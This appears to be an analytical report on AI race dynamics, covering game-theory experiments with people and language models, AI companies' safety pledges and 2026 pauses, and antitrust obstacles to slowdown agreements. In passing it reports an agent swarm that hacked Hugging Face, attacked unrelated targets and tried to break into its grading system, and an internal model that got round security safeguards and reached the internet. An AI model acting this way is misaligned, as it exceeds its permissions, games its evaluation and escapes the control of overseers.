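| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

None of these players shows the sharp drop in Unsafe choices that the evolutionary model predicts between 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match people's behaviour more closely by assuming that players only loosely favour strategies with higher payoffs and sometimes pick one at random.

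Claude Opus 5 came closest to following the payoffs. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, and its average of 33% suggests that it almost never chose it at 60% either. According to the payoff table above, that is the best policy for two companies that always make the same choice. Claude Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, so its rival followed the same policy, but a real company can't be sure that its rival will.

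Each model behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model can therefore match the human average without playing like a person. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human figure, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its next choice. That move was the best predictor for both people and Claude Sonnet 5.

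The two OpenAI models also raced in groups of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither language model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of competitors grew, although most of the one-shot models predict that pattern. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If everyone plays Safe, each of three companies earns 0.33 points a round, each of four earns nothing, and each of five loses 0.2. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, so small differences may be due to chance.

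A sentence describing the executive's personality affected the models' choices far more than the number of rivals did. Changing it from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is therefore hard to treat any of these rates as a model's natural attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Giving a model the arithmetic for each option, without changing the rules, raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%.

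### Talk, pledges and punishment

The people in the experiment couldn't talk to each other, make agreements or punish a reckless rival. Fernández Domingos and Han leave tests of these remedies to later work, so the evidence on them comes from less closely related games and from simulations.

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, participants act as government leaders and technology executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the game's developers as finding that companies generally end up racing, "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". This plausibly warns against relying on promises that nobody checks. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) bases its conclusions on the views of three senior facilitators, and doesn't compare games with and without a particular remedy.

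*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests communication directly, though in a game about war. Language models decide whether to attack rivals that may be about to attack them. Letting them send public messages reduced conflict to 42.5%. The models used the messages to announce intentions, propose informal rules, appeal to past cooperation and sometimes make threats. The remaining wars nearly always broke out at the start, and more of them began with an attack by one side alone. Communication may therefore have helped most models but left some that trusted a rival open to attack.

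In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied punishments and rewards in a longer race between Safe and Unsafe development. They simulated 100 players, who tend to copy whoever earns more, and calculated which strategies spread. The final prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter.

A prize won at the Safe speed is worth 1 per unit of time. An Unsafe player moves 1.5 times as fast, so its prize is worth 1.5. Two Safe players share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two Unsafe players get 0.75 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster, so players do better if everyone is Safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. But an Unsafe player facing a Safe one gets the full 1.5, multiplied by the same chance, and the Safe player gets nothing. If a rival is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe,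 Unsafe remains the better choice until the risk reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players who copy the more successful ones therefore end up Unsafe, although they would all do better if everyone were Safe.

Punishment in this model means slowing an Unsafe rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it. This slows the punisher too. If punishment is strong enough to stop both players, punishers have the advantage over Unsafe players throughout the range from 33% to 78%, because an Unsafe player can no longer win the prize from them. Milder punishment helps in only part of that range. If it slows the punisher only a little, it can also suppress Unsafe play when the risk is below 33%, where players would be better off taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

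Rewards that speed up a Safe rival avoid that problem but usually reduce Unsafe play less. They also have to be generous. If normal Safe speed is 1, and a reward adds 3 to the receiver's speed and subtracts 1.5 from the giver's, rewarding beats Unsafe play at risks above 44%. Even then, few players give rewards, because a Safe player does better by accepting them and giving none.

Pledges could also avoid over-regulation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), players decide before the race whether to promise to be Safe. The promise binds only if both players make it, and only a player who breaks it can be punished. At risks below 33%, most players end up refusing to promise and openly playing Unsafe. In the lower part of the range from 33% to 78%, the most common strategy is to make the promise, keep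 it and punish players who break it. At higher risks, most players are Safe without making a promise.

Players in this model can't exploit a cautious rival by refusing to sign, because those willing to sign also play Unsafe if their rival refuses. But they can gain by signing and then cheating if punishment is weak. In the favourable case, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. If the punisher has to stop completely to slow the cheat that much, some players sign and cheat. An outside institution can do the punishing with similar results. Few companies could slow a rival to a third of its speed by themselves, so the version with an institution seems closer to what a real agreement would need.

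Both simulations also assume that a disaster hurts only the developer who took the risk. If it hurt the public as well, Safe development would become better for society at a threshold below 33%. Some of what these models count as over-regulation would then be justified, and letting companies refuse to sign without penalty would be more dangerous.

### From players to companies

Such games are better suited to testing the theory's assumptions than to predicting what companies will do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on firms responding when a rival speeds up, and people did tend to respond to Unsafe with Unsafe and to Safe with Safe. Under the theory, a higher private risk should also make players more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no difference. If companies behaved similarly, increasing an already severe penalty would do little to slow them.

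It is far from certain that companies would behave like the players, because the prize was worth £2 and the race lasted minutes. Nobody could lose a job or ruin an employer. A company's decision involves executives, a board and investors, who may restrain a reckless chief executive or push a cautious one to hurry. Companies also deal with one another for years and have reputations to protect. These differences could make real companies either more or less careful than the players.

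The screen also showed players how much risk they had built up, so they knew their odds. Companies have to estimate the danger, and a company that wants to win can choose to believe a low estimate. Experiments with known odds leave out recklessness of this kind.

The most important difference is that the setback in the game hits only the player who took the risk. Suppose a disaster wiped out both players' earnings, and its probability was the same whether one or both of them played Unsafe. Against an Unsafe rival, playing Unsafe would still be worth 68 × (1 − *R*), but the value of playing Safe would fall from 5.4 to 5.4 × (1 − *R*). Unsafe would be the better reply at any risk below 100%, so the 92.1% limit would disappear. Deliberately staying half a step behind, which made restraint worthwhile at a maximum risk of 90%, would no longer protect the loser from the disaster.

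## What AI companies have said and done about slowing down

AI companies have faced the same choice in practice, with a lot of money at stake, and what they said, promised and did is on public record. A company risks almost nothing by saying that everyone should slow down. It risks more by making a promise, because breaking it would damage the company's reputation, though a promise with wide exceptions is easy to keep. Postponing a training run is the best evidence of what a company will accept, because the company loses time in the race.

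### Early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

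In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI promised to act as though it felt no enmity towards a careful rival. A follower with no enmity has no reason to cut safety, because it values a rival's success as much as its own. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it has never announced that any rival met both conditions.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", so the letter asked the laboratories to act together. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and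 unveiled his own AI company, xAI, that July.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. That may mean only that the models of those years were not very dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), similarly argued that a pause at the time of the 2023 letter would have made little sense, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compared studying the risks with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

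Anthropic held back once in this period. It has written that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the commercial race. Anthropic began offering Claude the following March, when it was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had. Because Anthropic had kept the model to itself, OpenAI had little to respond to. Anthropic's unilateral restraint delayed the race by a few months at most.

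### Promises with an exception for rivals

Starting in 2023, the leading companies wrote policies stating when they would hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual design. A company names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and tests whether its models are approaching them. When a model gets close, the company must protect the model's weights against theft and add safeguards before deploying it. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that follows its policy may have to wait, even though the policy doesn't directly limit speed.

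Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that in such a case "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It said it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

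OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company announced. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the rival had done this, and would judge that lowering its own safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also say publicly that it had lowered them, and keep them stricter than the rival's.

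That last condition limits how far companies can lower one another's safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies have safeguards at level 10 and each may drop to just above a rival that undercuts it. If a fourth company releases a dangerous system at level 4, the other three may all drop to 5. They can't then cite one another's lower safeguards as a reason to drop further. But the least careful company, even if it is small, has determined how far all the others may drop.

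The reasoning behind these exceptions is sounder for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little danger. The risk of a developer losing control of its AI system is different, because each company's system could escape separately. The exceptions make more sense if the most advanced system creates nearly all the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, than if every company's systems add to it, as in Gan's.

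Anthropic changed its policy again in February 2026. The original policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The new version no longer made that commitment unilaterally, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and that it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its competitors continued.

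A promise to wait only when ahead fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a large lead lets a company be more cautious. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's model less well, because there the leader has to give up its lead before a rival will slow down. The promise also gives rivals no commitment to match when companies are level, which is when each has the most to fear from slowing down alone.

One would expect these exceptions both from companies in an assurance game, in which racing is the best reply to a rival that races, and from companies that already want to race and want a justification for it. Only a company's behaviour when a rival slows down can distinguish between these explanations, and nobody had much chance to observe that before August 2026.

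### From warnings to a plan

In *When AI Builds Itself*, a report published on June 4, 2026, Anthropic warned that within two years AI systems might design, train and improve their own successors, with people playing a shrinking part. This is called recursive self-improvement. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic used the report to call on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

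Anthropic didn't offer to be the first to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name, reprints the company's explanation that a pause by one laboratory would put someone else in front without creating "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". On this view, society should decide the pace, and a company that stops alone leaves that decision to its rivals.

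The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July and eventually carried 1,386 signatures. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signatories. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company. But the letter asked for the means to slow down, so a company could support it without changing its plans. One comment published with the letter warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

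The question then became more urgent when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

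OpenAI was also testing a coming model, Astra. On August 7, it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model and was slowing it down, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. "Critical" is a danger threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Eleven days later, the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings as the reasons, and lists work on alignment, securing research environments and monitoring models' written reasoning.

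A leading company had publicly slowed down while its rivals remained free to race. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not announce a slowdown in response.

Less than four weeks later, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He now believed that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. Similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he thought every company should act as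 though the OpenAI incident had been its own.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check what it does.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

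Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't slow development. Amodei left the limit on speed to be set by an agreement. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, and that a coordinated slowdown would spare each of them the commercial cost.

### Agreement in public, and an accord without a speed limit

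Within hours of the essay's publication, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that the others train on, had objected to slowing down.

Altman offered the most. Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Altman also accepted that putting safety first would require sacrifices and said they would be worth making, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). These replies are evidence that the heads of the leading companies want to be seen as preferring a joint slowdown. However, every player in both the prisoner's dilemma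 and the assurance game prefers both slowing down to both racing, so we can't tell from public agreement which game the companies are in.

Seventeen days later, on September 29, the US government had a chance to turn this agreement into a rule when President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the audits are to be independent and the standards include protection against AI gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

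The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. If Gan's model of pauses is right, that expansion makes a later agreement harder to keep, because anyone who broke it would have more computing power to race with. The audits could still help if they show companies what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need that information before they can hold each other back, but they also need a shared idea of what counts as going too fast, which the accord doesn't provide.

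AI companies have not settled on a way to slow down. The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman took his staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. The publication doubted that all the leading developers could agree on how to coordinate a slowdown.

Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals on November 30 that took different forms. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. The government could also block training that posed an unacceptable risk.

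Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that the limit would move as safety techniques improved, and that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

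Amodei's waiting period would slow every step, even if safety work was going well, whereas a moving ceiling would slow a company only once it got close, and might then stop it for years. A company well below the ceiling would probably prefer the ceiling, and one about to reach it might prefer the waiting period. So rivals who sincerely want a common rule could still fail to agree on one, and each could keep racing while they negotiate. OpenAI's essay also praises competition for driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, so it argues for a limit on AI but not for ending the race.

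### What the companies gave up

The two leading companies had by then done several things that slowed their own work or their own sales:

| When | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some frontier training | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber capabilities |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models | An internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet |
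| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest | Better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic began a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |

OpenAI disclosed the September training pause only on November 30, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public sooner. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Jain said the model had not met the company's standards. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned, and OpenAI's researchers could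 keep working in the meantime. Shelving a model shows that a company will give up sales for safety, but it may do little to slow progress at the capability frontier.

Anthropic's delay concerned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if the security and alignment work isn't finished in January. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (爱范儿, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety projects, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000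 security problems in its internal systems, and had begun checking how major new training methods affect alignment before using them.

Six weeks is long relative to the gaps between leading American companies, which Amodei says are usually only a few months, according to 爱范儿. It is half of a three-month lead. But Lifland puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of postponement.

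The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. Lifland's group entered a six-week delay to one pretraining run, let the rest of research and development continue, and compared when dangerous capabilities arrived with and without the delay. The effect is small because researchers can still improve their methods with the models they have, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. The postponed model should therefore be better than it would have been in November. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay, so the figure depends on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about what drives progress.

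Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales of its next model but only a few days of technical progress, which makes a pretraining delay an expensive way to slow frontier progress. If the aim is to fix security and alignment before training a stronger system, as Amodei said, the number of days is a poor measure of the delay's value. Fixing 18,000 security problems may reduce the danger even if superhuman AI arrives on the same date. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, moving staff to safety should also make restraint easier.

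During the 14-day wait, by contrast, Anthropic may sell a new model but may not use it to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait directly slows research but need not reduce sales. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article from another Chinese outlet, Amodei argues for such a short wait because it rules out the tightest loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait also gives people time to study the new model before it is used for that work.

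Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Amodei's offer to slow down almost too small to discuss. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, though he thought the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that speed to 85 km/h. He supposes that AI might reach a decisive level of capability after six more generations of Claude, and six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

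Lifland views the waiting period more favorably. He calls its effect non-negligible, thinks practicing such a rule is useful in itself, and recommends making the period longer than 60 to 90 days. He objects more to Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small while pausing development remains "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

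The wording also leaves Anthropic some discretion, because the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models those are. The wait covers research aimed at improving capabilities, though some safety research improves them as well. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it. Amodei asks for a law that would impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has accepted alone. The difference roughly indicates how much more a company will slow down when its rivals must do the same.

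Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% to $98.85 early on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and traders were also reacting to Amodei's proposals for a law. But if they had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose its place in the race, the price should have fallen. They thought either that the delay would do little harm or that a reputation for caution was worth more than the lost time.

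### Did any rival slow down in response?

In 2026, OpenAI paused in August, Amodei called for pacing in September, OpenAI paused its strongest models that same month, and Anthropic postponed its training in November. This looks at first like two companies responding to each other. If they had been, it would be the best evidence so far that they are in an assurance game.

OpenAI attributed its pauses to what its own models had done. Amodei cited recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident, not OpenAI's decision to slow down, which had not moved Anthropic when it was new. The companies may simply have been frightened by the same events rather than responding to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bad enough scare can slow a leader whatever its rival does. Such restraint would last only as long as the fear, whereas restraint that depended on a rival's behaviour could last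 longer.

Secrecy also made it hard for companies to respond to each other's slowdowns. OpenAI revealed its September pause about two months late, and Anthropic announced its delay in the month when training was supposed to start. The deployment lag that hides a company's speedup in the models has also hidden slowdowns in practice.

When Amodei offered to admit evaluators to Anthropic, Altman promised on the same day to match the offer. Admitting evaluators slows a company much less than pausing training does. OpenAI published its essay on the same day as Anthropic's November delay, but neither Lotz nor 第一财经 reported a new pause to match Anthropic's. December 2026 has only just begun, so it is early to expect one.

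There is no public sign that Google DeepMind or xAI slowed their training, although Hassabis and Musk had both backed the call in September. One of the angry users quoted by InfoQ hoped that Google would crush both companies, and had been enjoying Neon, a model Google had released the week before. The release showed that Google was still competing, but not how fast it was training its next model. Google might have slowed without saying so, but a slowdown its rivals couldn't see would not have reassured them.

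The industry as a whole was speeding up while its leaders talked about slowing down. Using figures OpenAI published in November on how well its base models predict text they haven't seen, METR calculated that the models' errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Most of the more recent period came before the pauses, so we can't use the figure to judge whether the pauses worked, but it does suggest that a delay of a few weeks would be hard to notice.

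### Race to the top

Amodei argues that one company can change the others without an agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. In his account, safety techniques spread once a company publishes them. Responsible practices attract good employees, which pushes other companies to adopt them, and detailed public accounts of risk help society oversee the industry. In his November essay, he says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

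This claim about incentives could well be true. In the original argument, a company cuts safety to improve its place in the race. If scarce researchers prefer careful companies, being careful also improves its place. However, the evidence in the essay is Amodei's own account of his recruiting, and he has an interest in being believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice to please the company, leading other companies to overestimate how much recruits care.

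Some of the public record supports Amodei. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. Amodei also points out that the White House accord recommended steps like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had accepted first. But governments were pressing for safety policies at the same time, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so rivalry over reputation can't be the only reason for them.

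Weaker standards may spread the same way. Anthropic broadened its exception for reckless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar one six months later. The order doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, either here or with the original policies. Still, anyone who counts the policies as a success for the race to the top should consider the exceptions too. Anthropic had hoped to raise its competitors' standards, but in February 2026 it gave up its unilateral promise to stop, citing those competitors.

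Anthropic has not always acted before its competitors. OpenAI paused training first. InfoQ reports that Amodei noted in a footnote to his November essay that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer, one of the practices he now wanted the law to require. If Anthropic learned this from OpenAI, then one company's safety practices can benefit the others, but that company doesn't have to lead the capability race.

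Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running both the race to the top and the capability race, and drawing its rivals into both. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others for the better, though less strongly. The case for staying in the lead therefore depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra speed, and Amodei estimates neither. He says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

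The practices that have spread so far, such as published policies, risk reports and on-site evaluators, cost a company some money and may embarrass it, but they leave it free to develop AI as fast as before. Employees and customers can also see these practices and reward them. Slowing down is harder to spread this way, because it leaves a company with less to offer the same employees and customers, who also like to be at the frontier. Evidence that it had spread would be a rival delaying its own training because Anthropic had, without a frightening incident of its own to explain the delay. By early December 2026, no rival had announced such a delay, and Amodei was asking for a law.

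## What an agreement between competitors would need: antitrust, checking and coverage

Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing not to compete, and Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI companies would need a narrow waiver from it before they could hold certain conversations about safety. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had already agreed to slow down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). An agreement on pace has to survive lawsuits like this one, give its members some way to check on one another, and cover enough developers that those left out can't simply take the lead.

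### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers are usually illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff only has to prove the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, the companies may reply that it helps competition in other ways, and the court considers whether a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit. Customers who win can collect three times what they lost.

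Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union draws a similar line, and it specifically bars competitors from agreeing to limit technical development. The European Commission can punish agreements that restrict competition "by object", meaning that they are harmful by nature, without showing any effect on the market. For other agreements, it has to show an effect. A restrictive agreement is still allowed if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. An agreement to slow progress would have trouble meeting the first condition, though companies might argue that safer AI is a form of progress. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. EU rules also bind American companies that sell in Europe, so an American waiver would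 remove only part of the legal risk.

Neither law forbids companies from reaching the same decision separately. If OpenAI slows down because it has seen Anthropic slow down, and the two have no understanding between them, both have acted legally. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm keeps pace with safety as long as its rival does, could therefore be lawful. But firms already racing have to change what they expect of each other before they can reach that equilibrium, and the obvious way to do that is to talk.

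The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic* argue that the companies negotiated in public, with Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that his company would not hold off until it had a new law or a waiver from antitrust rules. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They have no internal documents, and Stan notes that they don't allege the safety concerns are fake. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the harm they claim is that paid AI subscriptions will be worth less to consumers.

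Agreeing that everybody should slow down is far from agreeing on a specific pace. OpenAI can also point out that it attributed its pauses to its own models, as one would expect if it had decided alone. But even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers will read the complaint before they approve another meeting with competitors.

### Two cases about cars

The closest American precedent is a 1969 lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of having agreed since the 1950s not to compete on pollution-control equipment. The carmakers shared their patents on this equipment free of charge, but the government said they had also agreed that none of them would install a device before the others. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model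 year. The state then approved devices made by outside suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own a year earlier than they had said was possible. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether such an agreement is illegal per se.

The European Commission ruled on a similar case in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. For more than five years they discussed it at technical meetings and agreed on matters such as the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, which let them avoid competing to exceed the legal minimum. The Commission found a restriction "by object", meaning it did not have to prove that the agreement had harmed competition, and fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the others. This was the first time the Commission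 had punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, without any price-fixing. The Commission also told the companies which of their contacts had been acceptable, including work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

In both cases competition would have given the public cleaner air. AI companies would argue instead that competition makes their products more dangerous and an agreement would make them safer. The difference is real, but an American court might refuse to consider it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court declined to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

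### Standards, warnings and speed limits

The law treats agreements among AI companies very differently depending on what they restrict:

| Agreement | Example | Probable treatment | What would make it illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | No release before certain tests | Case by case | A promise not to exceed the standard, or a standard written to exclude a rival |
| Sharing information about risks | Warning rivals of a security flaw | Case by case, usually acceptable | Revealing prices, release dates or research plans |
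| Speed limit | No large training runs for six months | Possibly illegal per se in the US and by object in the EU | The limit itself |

A testing standard can also slow a company down. If the tests take 60 days, every model comes out 60 days later than it could have. But members can still compete to finish the tests sooner or to build models that pass the first time, whereas a six-month limit on training leaves them nothing to compete over for six months. Companies that want to slow down and stay within the law therefore have a reason to write demanding tests. This works only if the tests measure something real, because a standard that delays models for no technical reason is in effect an agreement to limit the pace of development.

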